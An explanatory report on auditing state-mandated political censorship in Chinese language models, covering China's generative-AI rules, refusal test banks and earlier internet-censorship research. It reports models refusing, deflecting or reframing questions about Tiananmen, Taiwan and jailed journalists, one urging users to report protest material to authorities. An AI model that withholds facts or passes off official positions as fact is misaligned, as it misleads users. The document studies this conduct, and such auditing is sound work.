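# Auditing State-Mandated Content Constraints in Language Models

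## What state-mandated constraints are and what an audit looks for

A state-mandated constraint is a limit on a language model's output that a government requires and a company implements. Language models generate text in reply to a request and power chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek. China has the most developed rules of this kind for political content. Since 2023, researchers have audited models from Chinese companies by asking several models the same questions and comparing the replies.

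One such question is a request to describe a photograph. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models, in Chinese, only what Jeff Widener's photograph of 5 June 1989 contained. It shows a lone man standing before a column of tanks in Beijing the morning after the army's crackdown on the Tiananmen protests. GLM-4.6V-Flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu, described four tanks in formation on a wide road, a pedestrian in a white shirt, and a "solemn and dignified" atmosphere, but did not mention the date or the event. Claude Opus 4.7, from the American company Anthropic, identified the picture as "Tank Man", gave the date, street and photographer, and added that many see it as a symbol of individual courage against state power. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B declined to describe another picture, of protest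 banners on Beijing's Sitong Bridge in 2022. It wrote that the banner violated Chinese law and "core socialist values", and that citizens should report such material to the authorities.

Model size may account for part of this contrast. Claude Opus 4.7 is a large commercial system, whereas Yang and colleagues used the smallest suitable model from each developer they audited, and a small model may not recognise a famous picture. Across their nine models, two of them from outside China, between 77 and 92 percent of answers omitted or garbled facts that a faithful description needed. Limited ability could explain why GLM left out the date, but it does not explain Qwen's refusal well, because that refusal depended on identifying the banner's political content.

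### Who sets the limit and who builds it

Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* defines censorship as "government-mandated content restrictions implemented by companies under regulatory compulsion". This definition depends on why a company restricts content. A company whose chatbot avoids politics because customers dislike the subject is not carrying out a state mandate, even if the chatbot gives the same apology, word for word, as a censored one. An auditor therefore cannot distinguish the two cases from the apology alone.

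Under what political scientists call delegated enforcement, the state sets a duty and companies build the controls to meet it. China has long governed its internet this way. Platforms monitor and delete posts, while the Cyberspace Administration of China monitors the platforms and can fine them or shut them down. In 2023, new rules extended this arrangement to generative AI. Certain services must now complete a filing (a registration and security assessment) before they open to the public. The assessment uses a refusal question bank, a set of test questions that the service must decline.

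*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the step between the duty and the control as translation. Someone at the company has to turn legal phrases such as "national unity" and "social stability" into instructions for a machine. If the penalty for letting a forbidden answer through is heavy and the penalty for refusing a harmless question is slight, the company has good reason to refuse broadly, and the result may be stricter than anything the state asked for. Two companies under the same law may also set different limits.

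Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* has an example of the second effect. The press-freedom group asked three Chinese chatbots about China's place in its World Press Freedom Index, which was 178th of 180 in 2025. DeepSeek apologised that it had not been trained to answer. This is a refusal, an answer that openly declines the request. Baidu's Ernie called the organisation a "Western political instrument". This is reframing, an answer that engages with the question but presents the official position as fact. Alibaba's Qwen gave the previous year's ranking and added an assurance that the government protects free expression. A third type of answer, deflection, withholds what the user asked for without openly declining. Asked twice why the journalist Zhang Zhan was in prison, DeepSeek wrote both times about China's independent judiciary and the dangers of disinformation,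 without mentioning her name. The results come from around a hundred prompts by an advocacy group, one of which was about the group itself, so they are more useful as illustrations than as measurements.

### Where a constraint can sit

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the web. In post-training, they teach it how to answer, including what to refuse, by training it further on sample answers and people's ratings of its replies. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) explains that post-training changes the same parameters, the numbers inside the model, that already encode its knowledge and skills, so it is not a separate layer that can be removed to reveal a neutral model.

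A service filter, by contrast, is software outside the model that blocks a user's input or the model's output. In the tests for *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a benchmark on information operations, the company Moonshot returned a content-filter error for 55 of 200 prompts critical of China sent to its model Kimi K3. Filters can also act after the model has answered, as evidently happened when DW, the German broadcaster, asked DeepSeek in English whether Taiwan is a sovereign state. The chatbot produced a 662-word analysis of the island's government and legal status, but seconds later "Let's talk about something else" replaced it.

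Users can avoid a company's filter by running an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on their own computer. Fortune (2025) ran a small downloadable relative of DeepSeek's R1 on a laptop. It answered questions about the Tiananmen massacre and about Xi Jinping, whom the online R1 would not discuss. It still would not say whether Xi had done anything bad, but readily answered the same question about Donald Trump. The comparison with the online R1 is loose because DeepSeek made the small version by training another company's model on R1's outputs, but the remaining refusal did not come from DeepSeek's servers.

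The location of a constraint matters for people outside China. A filter applies only to one company's service, as Liu and colleagues point out, whereas a restriction in the parameters is present in every copy of the model. Users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen more than three billion times, and companies including Airbnb and Uber have adopted it, according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*.

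### Three causes and the paths between them

Knowing where a constraint is located does not explain why it is there. There are three competing explanations, and the clearest way to define each is by what would have to change for the model to answer differently.

A refusal has a regulatory cause if the model would answer the question once the law stopped applying to its developer alone and the developer rebuilt the model as it pleased. It has a data cause if changing only the text available for training would change the answer, with the law and the developer's policies left as they are. It has a training cause if it comes from a choice the developer would have made without the law, and the answer would change only if the developer chose differently. Such choices are common. Safety training on violent or hateful requests can make a model generally reluctant to answer anything that resembles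 them, and a company may judge that its customers prefer a bland assistant. Claude's answer to a second photograph of the tanks, for example, included the caveat that it could not identify individuals or confirm the exact moment, and Chinese rules for domestic AI services are an unlikely source of Anthropic's caution.

One answer can pass more than one of these tests or fail all of them. For example, a model's training text may have contained nothing about June 1989, and its developer may also have trained it to avoid the subject to comply with the law. Removing only the law would still leave the model ignorant, and adding only the missing text would still leave it silent, so each cause would look irrelevant when tested alone.

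The causes also run into one another, because the law has several ways of reaching an answer:

- The company turns its legal duty into rules for the model, and post-training rewards answers that follow them.
- The company drops risky sources before pretraining, so the model never encounters the text.
- The company puts a filter around the finished model, which may itself contain no restriction at all.
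- Earlier censorship and state media have already shaped the public web, and every developer that trains on Chinese text takes in the result, wherever it has its headquarters.

The developer's own preferences come in alongside, mostly through post-training and the selection of data.

Pan and Xu quote the regulator's report on a 2025 enforcement campaign, during which the Chinese developer BaiChuan "stopped using questionable data sources" and adopted strict standards for collecting web pages. If a later BaiChuan model has no information about a protest as a result, the training data and the law both explain the gap. A study that treats "training data" and "regulation" as competing explanations will misclassify the case.

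Censors remove text from the public web, and state media add text to it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found wording from China's Publicity Department in the open datasets that developers train on, and they argue that governments thereby influence models they do not regulate. This report counts that influence as a data cause, even though a state is behind it, because the regulatory cause covers only law that applies to the developer in question. The distinction is partly a matter of definition, but it also matters in practice. If China repealed its AI rules tomorrow, a developer could train its next model differently within months, but most of the posts that censors deleted over two decades would stay deleted.

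### Why similar refusals are only a clue

Models from competing Chinese companies decline many of the same questions. This much overlap would be unlikely if each company had chosen its refusals independently, so it is evidence of a common cause. But the overlap alone doesn't show which cause, because the companies have several things in common. They are subject to the same law, draw on the same Chinese-language web, and sell to the same public. They also borrow from one another. DeepSeek's small models, for example, began as Qwen and Llama models, and a model can inherit refusals this way without anyone deciding on them again.

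Audits usually group models by developer origin, the country where the developer is headquartered. Liu and colleagues warn that origin reflects training data, architecture and alignment choices as well as regulation, so a gap between Chinese and American models cannot isolate the effect of the law. Pan and Xu lean towards regulation as the main explanation for the gap they measured, but they also say their comparison does not establish causation.

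Differences between Chinese models do not rule out the law as a cause of their behavior. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, that DeepSeek's latest model often refuses political questions, and that other recent Chinese models rarely refuse but often endorse official positions. Because the state delegates enforcement to companies, their models would differ somewhat even if every company had the same legal motive.

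Narrower comparisons rule out some competing explanations. A model that handles less-sensitive topics well, meaning questions about China that the state does not suppress, but fails on dissidents is probably neither weak nor cautious in general. Auditors can also keep a request the same and change its referent, the country or place it is about. When Liu and colleagues asked Kimi for help with a lawful petition, it supplied an organising plan for a Canadian city but pointed the user to official channels for Chinese cities. They also varied collective-action potential, the degree to which a request would help people organise rather than voice an opinion, because Chinese social media censors have cared more about organising than about complaint. Refusals that follow this distinction match the state's priorities more closely than general caution would. However, the American models in the same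 experiment also refused more often when a request concerned China, so sensitivity to the referent does not by itself prove that Chinese law is the cause.

A model's explanation for a refusal is weak evidence of the actual cause, because the model generates the explanation the same way it generates any other text. Qwen cited Chinese law in its refusal over the Sitong Bridge photograph. The developer may have trained it to give that reason, or it may have picked up the phrasing from official notices in its training text.

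### What an outside auditor can and cannot see

An outside auditor can send requests and collect replies in any language, as many times as the budget allows. Repeating a question is useful because the answers can vary. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3 models often state falsehoods about Falun Gong or the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly. A detailed correct answer is strong evidence that the model contains the facts. If it does, gaps in its training text cannot fully explain the false answers. The auditor can also see error codes, text that disappears after being displayed, release dates and the published law. With open weights, researchers can also run the model without the company's filter, examine its internal workings, or train it on further text and see how its answers change.

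A model's answers depend on how the auditor asks. Ozerov found that Chinese models took more pro-China positions in Chinese than in English, and that telling them they were running inside an American company generally made their positions less pro-China. An audit samples behaviour under particular conditions, and a user in Shanghai with a phone app may see different behaviour. Pan and Xu, who audited models through APIs, noticed in manual tests that censorship could also apply to a whole conversation or an account. On Ernie, certain prompts ended the exchange and erased it from the chat history. Researchers could find and count deleted social media posts, but only the person who receives a chatbot's refusal can see it, as Liu and colleagues observe.

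Most of the evidence about why a model responds as it does stays inside the company. Outsiders seldom have a commercial model's training text, the examples that taught it to refuse, the filter's word lists or the company's correspondence with the regulator. Reporters Without Borders asked DeepSeek and Baidu about their data sources and moderation policies and got no answer; Alibaba's spokesperson replied in general terms about governance. The problem extends beyond China. PBS reports that Meta's Oversight Board, which questioned chatbots about politics in English, could not determine what caused their responses. The Board could only suggest possible causes, namely biases in the training data or companies' weighing of legal risk.

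Even full access to those records would not establish that regulation caused a model's behavior. The records would show what a company did under the law, but not what it would have built without it. Nobody has built that counterfactual model, so auditors look for substitutes. Pan and Xu tested one, a version of ChatGLM that predated the 2023 rules, and found that it refused less often than the later Chinese models. They concede that this may be because ChatGLM came from a university.

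## How Chinese law turns into tests that every developer must pass

In July 2023 seven Chinese central government departments, led by the Cyberspace Administration, issued the rules that govern chatbots most directly, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). They took effect that August. Article 4 contains the political limits. Services must "uphold the Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of national and civic virtues, and must not produce content that other laws prohibit. The article lists examples of prohibited content without defining them, including inciting subversion or separatism, "harming the nation's image", undermining social stability and spreading "fake and harmful information".

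Article 9 gives the provider the legal responsibility of a content producer, so a company is responsible for its chatbot's output much as a publisher is for what it prints. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to deal with it promptly and report it, and names further training of the model as a way to correct the fault. The drafters therefore had in mind changes to the model itself as well as filters around it. Article 21 leaves most penalties to older laws on cybersecurity and data. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, criticise a company publicly, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

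Article 17 imposes the filing duty on services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", another undefined phrase.

### Filing in practice

Chinese lawyers describe a process more demanding than the registration it appears to be on paper, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which the pseudonymous contributor Bit Wise wrote for the newsletter ChinaTalk after interviews between April and June 2024. The algorithm registration introduced in 2022 remains largely a formality, but the Cyberspace Administration has added a separate large-model filing for public chatbots and image generators. No regulation spells out this second filing.

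A company applying for approval submits its rules for the people who label training data, its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and a report on its own safety tests. It also gives officials test accounts so they can question the model before the public can use it. If officials dislike the answers, the company retrains the model and tries again, sometimes over several rounds. One lawyer said that a company cannot really fail, though some may repeat this process for a long time.

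Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say that many firms now merely register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, argues that regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance "until they felt satisfied with the safety and security of the models". The interviews support Sheehan's reading, at least for 2024, but do not reveal what the official test covers. Everyone whom Bit Wise interviewed expected it to focus on content, and some said that the agency outsources the testing, without saying to whom. They disagreed about whether provincial offices test models themselves or only forward the papers to Beijing. The government publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate.

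The number of filings has grown quickly from 190 in August 2024. By the end of 2025 it was 748, including 446 added that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The latest official notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), lists 1,245 filed services as of 31 October 2026. A further 955 applications call a filed model through an interface and need only a local registration. These applications must display the name and filing number of the model they use, which helps an auditor tell whether two apps use the same model.

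There were 133 new filings in September and October 2026, more than two a day. In 2024, when the total was still below 200, a lawyer said that the agency was already struggling to keep up. Unless the agency has greatly expanded its testing since then, it probably relies heavily on what companies report about themselves, so the instructions for self-assessment are important.

### From legal phrase to question bank

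The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, first published those instructions in full in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in February 2024. A company may test itself or hire an assessor. If it tests itself, its legal representative, head of safety assessment and head of legal review must all sign the report. A failed item does not automatically disqualify the application, because the company may explain the failure and describe its plan to fix it.

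A national standard followed, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, not mandatory, but according to its introduction it supports filing, testing and evaluation, so a company that needs a filing has good reason to follow it.

Both documents list the same 31 risks. Eight are violations of core socialist values, nine are forms of discrimination, five are types of commercial misconduct, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The remaining two are inaccurate and useless answers in specialised services such as medical information. The political risks are among the violations of core socialist values, and their wording closely follows Article 4.

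For example, the standard lists harming the nation's image in the same item as endangering national security and national interests. For that item, a company following the recommended method collects at least 200 keywords, at least 50 questions for testing the model's output, and at least 20 questions that the model must refuse. Neither document gives an example of a statement that harms the nation's image. Someone at the company therefore has to decide whether, say, China's place in a press-freedom ranking belongs in the question bank, and the model then learns that decision.

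The main figures in the 2025 standard are these:

| Check | Minimum size | Passing mark | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each data source | Random sample, before and after collection | No more than 5 percent illegal or unhealthy content | Main text |
| Training data as a whole | 4,000 items by hand, and 10 percent of the data by software | 96 percent clean by hand, 98 percent by software | Appendix B |
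| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords, with weekly updates | None | Appendix B |
| Output test | Bank of 2,000 questions, sample of 1,000 | 90 percent of answers free of all 31 risks | Mark in main text, sizes in Appendix B |
| Questions to refuse | Bank of 500, sample of 300 | Refusal rate of at least 95 percent | Duty in main text, figures in Appendix B |
| Questions to answer | Bank of 500, sample of 300 | Refusal rate of at most 5 percent | Duty in main text, figures in Appendix B |

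Appendix B is labeled "for reference", so a company could in principle show compliance another way. The 2024 document had the same figures in its main text, but it already phrased the sizes of the libraries and banks as recommendations.

The limit on data sources applies to each source as a whole, and a source can be an entire web domain or open dataset. "Illegal and unhealthy" content covers 29 of the 31 risks. If six percent of a news site's pages contain such content, the company must exclude the entire site. It must also filter the data it does collect. How much these exclusions change a model's answers is a separate question.

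The Standardization Administration of China applies the 90 percent mark for outputs to "model-generated content", which it defines as what the model produces before any other processing. A service filter therefore cannot make a failing model pass, so the company has to build at least part of the constraint into the parameters. Providers must also screen users' input and cut off people who repeatedly enter forbidden material. The 2024 document set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day, while the 2025 standard lets the company choose a number and announce it. Pan and Xu may have run into this rule when Baidu's Ernie ended conversations altogether.

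### Why a model cannot pass by refusing everything

The model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and answer all others. To check this, the company builds a second bank of questions that the model should not refuse. These cover China's political system, beliefs, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", along with subjects such as gender and health, so a chatbot that declined every question about Chinese politics would fail.

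A question about the merits of one-party rule might well belong in the bank of questions that models should answer, but the reply must still avoid harming the nation's image. Giving the official account satisfies both requirements. TC260 had also told providers to guide their models towards "positive" content. These rules therefore predictably encourage reframing, and an auditor who counts only refusals could mistake a switch from refusals to reframing for a relaxation of control. Such a switch would fit Ozerov's results for recent Chinese models, but this does not show that the standard caused it, since a company could also prefer a chatbot that always has an answer.

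The two-sided test gives companies only a weak reason not to over-refuse, because each company writes the questions that its model must answer and can choose easy ones.

### What a pass proves

Suppose an assessor draws 300 questions from the refusal question bank, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. That means 285 refusals, or at most 15 answers. Suppose also that the model's true refusal rate on questions of this kind is 93 percent. If it answers each question independently with probability 0.07, the number of answers, X, follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 21 and a standard deviation of about 4.4. The chance of passing is

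P(X ≤ 15) = Σ (from k = 0 to 15) C(300, k) × 0.07^k × 0.93^(300−k) ≈ 0.10

So the model passes about one time in ten. With a true refusal rate of exactly 95 percent, it would pass 57 percent of the time, and with 97 percent, 98 percent of the time. A company that wants to pass on the first attempt should therefore train its model to refuse somewhat more often than the threshold requires, though this risks more refusals in the other bank, where they count against the model.

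If the weaker model could take the test five times, with a fresh sample each time, its chance of passing at least once would rise to about 42 percent. A smaller question bank would lower its chance. If the bank held only the minimum 500 questions, and the model refused exactly 93 percent of them and never changed its answers, its chance of passing on a single attempt would fall to about 3 percent, because a sample of 300 would cover most of the bank and its refusal rate would tend to be closer to 93 percent.

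But the choice of questions matters more than sampling error. The standard recommends that companies keep a bank of questions that provoke risky answers and use it to improve the model. If a company also uses its refusal question bank this way, the model can refuse 99 percent of the questions in the bank but still answer many that a journalist would ask.

The mix of questions also allows a model to pass despite answering many of the political questions it should refuse. The refusal question bank has to cover 17 risks with 20 questions each, or 340 of the 500. The three most plainly political risks (subversion, harm to national security or image, and separatism or instability) need only 60 questions between them. A sample of 300 from such a bank would contain about 36 of these, so a model that refused everything else could answer 15 of them, about four in ten, and still pass. Companies are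 unlikely to aim for that, given the penalties, but an auditor can learn little from a pass about how a model handles any one political subject.

### Enforcement after launch

Once a service is running, much of the pressure on it comes from "Clear and Bright", the Cyberspace Administration's periodic campaigns against particular kinds of online content and conduct. The 2025 campaign on AI covered training data, as BaiChuan's change of sources showed. Another began in April 2026, and its first targets included unfiled models, weak moderation, missing labels on AI-generated content, and "data poisoning", which means planting material in data to manipulate models' output.

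By July officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, removed more than six million pieces of content, dealt with 26,000 accounts and taken down nine open-source datasets, according to state news agency Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). These totals, which come from the regulator itself, show that enforcement is active, but they do not separate political content from malware, missing labels or paperwork offences.

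The report is more useful on how companies responded. Alibaba improved its keyword blocking and its matching of known illegal content. Zhipu built a moderation model that cross-checks long conversations in which a user's intent reverses partway through. DeepSeek added anomaly-detection software to its data collection and preparation. Huawei began checking apps in its store for filings. Because the same campaign produced a better filter at one company and cleaner training data at another, an outside auditor could find different behaviour at each.

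Provincial offices also used different methods from one another. Zhejiang's office had companies improve their models' judgement of meaning and run frequent regression tests, which check that a fault has not come back after an update. Jiangsu's office set up a channel for reports from the public, and Guangdong's combined technical patrols with site visits and formal summonses.

*Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, which analyses the related rules on labels, argues that regulators mainly try to keep non-compliance within a tolerable range and use recurring campaigns to deter it. If the same holds for political content, companies in practice have to guess what officials will tolerate at any given time. The Georgetown University centre that translated the Standardization Administration of China text also doubts how far regulators can enforce its stricter parts, because competition is fierce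 and Chinese companies release new models quickly.

### What changed in 2026

China still has no general AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* describes regulation that has grown one technology at a time, from recommendation algorithms to companion chatbots. The rule on companions is the main addition of 2026. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, warned that the draft could place significant new burdens on chatbot makers. The rule took effect on 15 July, and the summary in *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, concentrates on emotional dependence, personal data and the protection of children and older people. The rule gives officials another reason to inspect chatbots but seems to add little to the political limits. At the end of July the state planning agency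 said it would speed up work on a general AI law.

Seven services that run on the phone itself had also completed filing by mid-July, including Apple's and Samsung's. The 2025 standard requires these products to check the model's output against a keyword library on the device, update that library regularly, and keep logs that the company can retrieve. Apple and Samsung must meet Chinese rules for what they offer in China, but an audit that sorts models by developer origin would count them among the companies not subject to the rules.

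### What the rules do not cover

The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and others that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A bank's internal assistant should therefore be exempt, as should a university model used only in the laboratory. But some people in the industry told Bit Wise that regulators read "public" broadly and may include products meant for businesses. Selling access through an API, which connects the model to other companies' software, does not exempt a provider, because Article 22 counts it as providing a service.

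As written, the Measures do not cover a Chinese company that serves only users abroad, and Bit Wise suggests that some companies may launch overseas first while they wait for a filing at home. Article 20 lets the authorities take "technical measures" against foreign services that reach mainland users and break the rules, which in practice means blocking them.

The Measures do not mention downloadable weights. Publishing weights is not obviously a service that generates content for the public, so the more natural reading is that it requires no filing. Anyone who runs the model as a public chatbot in mainland China would still need to file. The phrase "and other means" in Article 22 leaves regulators room to disagree, and the removal of nine open datasets shows that they consider open releases within their reach.

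Even if release is unregulated, open-weight models can still carry the constraint. A developer that needs to file a service in China has to train the restrictions into the model, and making a second version without them for foreign users costs money and could attract official attention. The 2024 document gave developers another reason to restrict their models. It required anyone building a service on another company's model to choose a filed one, so a model that could not be filed was useless to Chinese customers. The 2025 standard omits both that requirement and an explicit ban on training on information the state has blocked. If a developer restricted an open-weight model only to comply in China, regulation caused the restriction, even though no rule required it in copies downloaded abroad.

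### What the rules predict

If these rules shape models, companies should agree most on the subjects that every compliance department would list. They work from the same 31 risks, thresholds and Article 4, and they may face the same assessors. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026) put the city's share of filed models at 30 percent in January, so a single municipal office oversees a large part of the market. A shared official test could produce more overlap than the companies' self-written question banks, but this is a guess because the test's contents are secret.

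Competitors also wrote the standard together. Its drafters include DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax, as well as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Working on the same committee gives companies a shared understanding of what vague phrases mean. But their engineers may have written down what they were already doing, so some of the similarity between their models may predate the standard. A match between the standard and a model's behaviour would therefore not show which led to the other. The dates of the successive rules offer one way to examine this.

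Models should differ most on borderline topics, because each company writes its own questions and the minimum quotas fix only part of each bank: 340 of the 500 questions to refuse, 1,130 of the 2,000 that test output, and 2,500 of the 10,000 keywords. The company chooses the rest. The standard neither defines a refusal nor prescribes its wording, so of two models that avoid the same topic, one could apologize and the other could change the subject. Auditors should therefore expect more overlap in topics than in phrasing. If competing models share unusual phrasing, borrowed training data or a common base model would explain it better than the law does.

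The 2025 standard requires question banks to cover every language and medium that a service supports, which the 2024 version did not. If companies follow it, newer models should show a smaller gap between Chinese and English, and restrictions on images should be closer to those on text. The recommended weekly updates to keywords and monthly updates to question banks also mean that a service can change its answers without changing its model. Audits of the same chatbot two months apart may therefore reflect different keyword lists or question banks.

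## What research on internet censorship offers an auditor of models

When China issued its rules on generative AI in 2023, researchers had been measuring how Chinese internet companies censor their users for about fifteen years. Like auditors of chatbots, they faced vague laws and companies that seldom discussed their methods. Some recorded posts and checked which ones later disappeared. Others submitted their own posts, tested apps with words they suspected were blocked, or extracted blocklists from an app's code.

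### Recording posts before censors delete them

The largest early study, *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013), depended on downloading posts before censors read them. During the first half of 2011, the team collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites, then checked repeatedly to see which had been deleted. Deletions were easy to recognise because the sites left notices. In the cases the team tracked most closely, censors removed most of the posts they objected to within 24 hours.

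The researchers chose 85 topics in advance and graded each by its expected political sensitivity. They graded the artist Ai Weiwei high, the one-child policy medium and a popular video game low. The grades predicted deletion poorly. Censors deleted 24 percent of posts on high-sensitivity topics, 17 percent on medium and 16 percent on low.

Sudden surges in discussion were more revealing. The team found 87 of them and traced each to an event. They then calculated what they called censorship magnitude:

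censorship magnitude = share of posts deleted during the surge − share deleted on the same topic at other times

The change in the censorship rate averaged 27 percentage points for events with collective-action potential, −1 for government policies and −4 for other news. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, for example, people in Zhejiang province rushed to buy salt because of a false rumour that its iodine would protect them from radiation. Censors deleted a large share of the posts about the rumour, even though it had nothing to do with the state. King and colleagues concluded that the censors tolerated criticism of the government but targeted posts that might lead to collective action, along with pornography and criticism of the censors themselves.

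An auditor of models can also subtract a baseline. If a model refuses 40 percent of questions about protests in a province, the figure means little until the auditor knows how often it refuses other questions about the same province. Surges in censorship are harder to use, because a model's parameters stay the same until the developer releases a new version, whereas censors in 2011 reacted to the news within a day. Only a service filter or a chatbot's live web search can respond that fast.

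The authors acknowledged that the method also missed posts that a site blocked before publication or that a user decided not to write, because there was nothing to download.

### Submitting posts to see what happens

In *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) submitted their own posts so that they could see which ones never appeared. Between April and July 2013 they opened two accounts on each of 100 Chinese sites and submitted 1,200 posts, all written by hand. Some posts concerned current events with collective-action potential, such as a village protest over farmland taken for a golf course. Others concerned government actions that had not led to street protests. For each event the team wrote posts for and against the government, kept the keywords and length similar across conditions, and assigned the posts to accounts at random.

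Writing about a collective-action event raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. Taking the government's side made no clear difference. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause than the 2011 data, but the experiment covered only four collective-action events.

The experiment also indicated how much the earlier method had missed. Two-thirds of the sites held at least some posts for review before publishing them. Automated review held 40 percent of all submissions, and 63 percent of those never appeared, so outside observers could not have seen about a quarter of the posts. The software seemed to rely on keywords and selected posts poorly. If anything, it held posts that favoured the government slightly more often than posts that attacked it. Human censors then corrected its mistakes.

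The team also set up its own social media site inside China, closed to the public, and asked the software vendor's support staff how to keep it within the rules. The staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. The forum software's automated review was off by default, but it had many options for turning it on, by keyword, user, address or time of day. This range of options helps explain why researchers who studied different sites had reached different conclusions about what China censors.

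The experiment is easier to run on a language model in one respect. King and colleagues had to keep their accounts believable, so no account could both praise and attack the government over the same event. An auditor can put every version of a request to the same model by opening a new conversation for each, as Liu and colleagues did with matched requests based on collective-action theory.

On a forum, the censor removed text that the user wrote, but in a chatbot exchange the user writes the question and the model writes the answer, and the company may object to either. If a model refuses "Why did the Party murder its own students?", it may be because of the accusation or because of the subject. To find out which, the auditor has to ask about the same event in neutral words.

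### Probing WeChat and search engines

Researchers can use fewer resources by drawing up a list of suspect words, sending them through a service and recording which ones fail to arrive. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, used such tests in *We (can't) Chat* to study the "709 crackdown", a wave of action against Chinese rights lawyers and activists that began on 9 July 2015. It found that Weibo, a service similar to Twitter, filtered searches on the subject and that WeChat, China's main chat app, blocked keywords and images.

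According to *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026), a 2016 study found that WeChat could block combinations of keywords as well as single words. Later work found that WeChat's servers applied more complex rules to images, and that search engines used similarly complex rules. Testing words one at a time would therefore have missed part of the censorship.

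Search engines were also an early case of Chinese restrictions affecting people outside China. ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship* reports that, as of 2022, Microsoft's Bing withheld search suggestions that the Chinese government considered sensitive, both in China and in the United States and Canada.

These tests need a good control. Knockel, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues (2015), in *Every Rose Has Its Thorn*, sent some apps the word "falun", from the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, and then the meaningless "galun", and compared the network traffic. If an app repeatedly sent both words in much the same way, the researchers concluded that the filter was on the company's server, not in the app. That control works because a keyword filter matches strings of characters. A language model responds to meaning, so the equivalent control is a sensible question in the same form about another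 movement or another country. Since a model may refuse one wording of a question and answer another, each question needs several wordings.

### How far companies censored the same things

Liu Xiaoyuan, a lawyer in Beijing, kept blogs with about a dozen hosts because each deleted different posts. His habit prompted MacKinnon to compare blog hosts systematically in *China's Censorship 2.0* (2009). Her team posted the same 108 items, from state news reports to dissidents' writing, on 15 hosts that served mainland China. The strictest host deleted more than half of the items, and the most lenient deleted one (MacKinnon, *Studying Chinese blog censorship*, 2008).

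No item was removed by all 15 blog hosts. Radio Free Asia's *How China Censors Blogs* lists the items removed most widely. Thirteen hosts removed a news item on Falun Gong, and 12 removed one on Tibetan independence. Two items were each removed by nine hosts: an extract from an open letter by the Dalai Lama, and an item about the website of the Tiananmen Mothers, relatives of people killed in 1989. The methods also varied. Some hosts deleted a post without explanation, some left an apology, some hid the post from other readers, and some replaced the forbidden words with asterisks.

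MacKinnon identified the companies only by letter in her published results because she feared that the authorities would punish the lenient ones. Audits of AI models generally name the developers, and a ranking of the most permissive Chinese models could lead the authorities to punish their developers.

Some apps stored their blocklist on the user's device, so other researchers could take the app apart and read the whole list instead of guessing which words to test. An early comparison of two chat apps, TOM-Skype and Sina UC, found 4,256 distinct keywords, of which only about 130 (3 percent) were on both lists.

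Knockel and colleagues, who cite that result, went on to four popular streaming apps. They collected 42 lists containing 17,547 distinct keywords and compared them by Jaccard similarity, the number of entries that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Lists from different companies had very little in common, even though all four apps blocked sexual content, Falun Gong and the names of Party officials. Two lists can have a low Jaccard score even when the longer one contains all of the shorter one, so the researchers also calculated what share of each list appeared in the other and took the larger figure. This revealed one exception, the app GuaGua, whose list was an old Sina UC list with a single keyword added. GuaGua's founders had worked on Sina UC and probably took the list with them.

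In *Measuring Decentralization of Chinese Keyword Censorship via Mobile Games*, Knockel, Ruan and Crete-Nishihata (2017) had enough keyword lists to test competing explanations. They extracted 132 lists from 113 games and checked whether pairs of games with something in common also had similar lists. They then repeated the analysis on a second sample of 167 lists from 129 games.

| What two games had in common | Correlation with list similarity, first sample | Second sample |
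|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Publisher | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Similar date of official approval | 0.16 | −0.06 |
| Genre | −0.01 | Not reported |
| Publisher's city | −0.01 | Not reported |
| Developer's city | −0.01 | Not reported |

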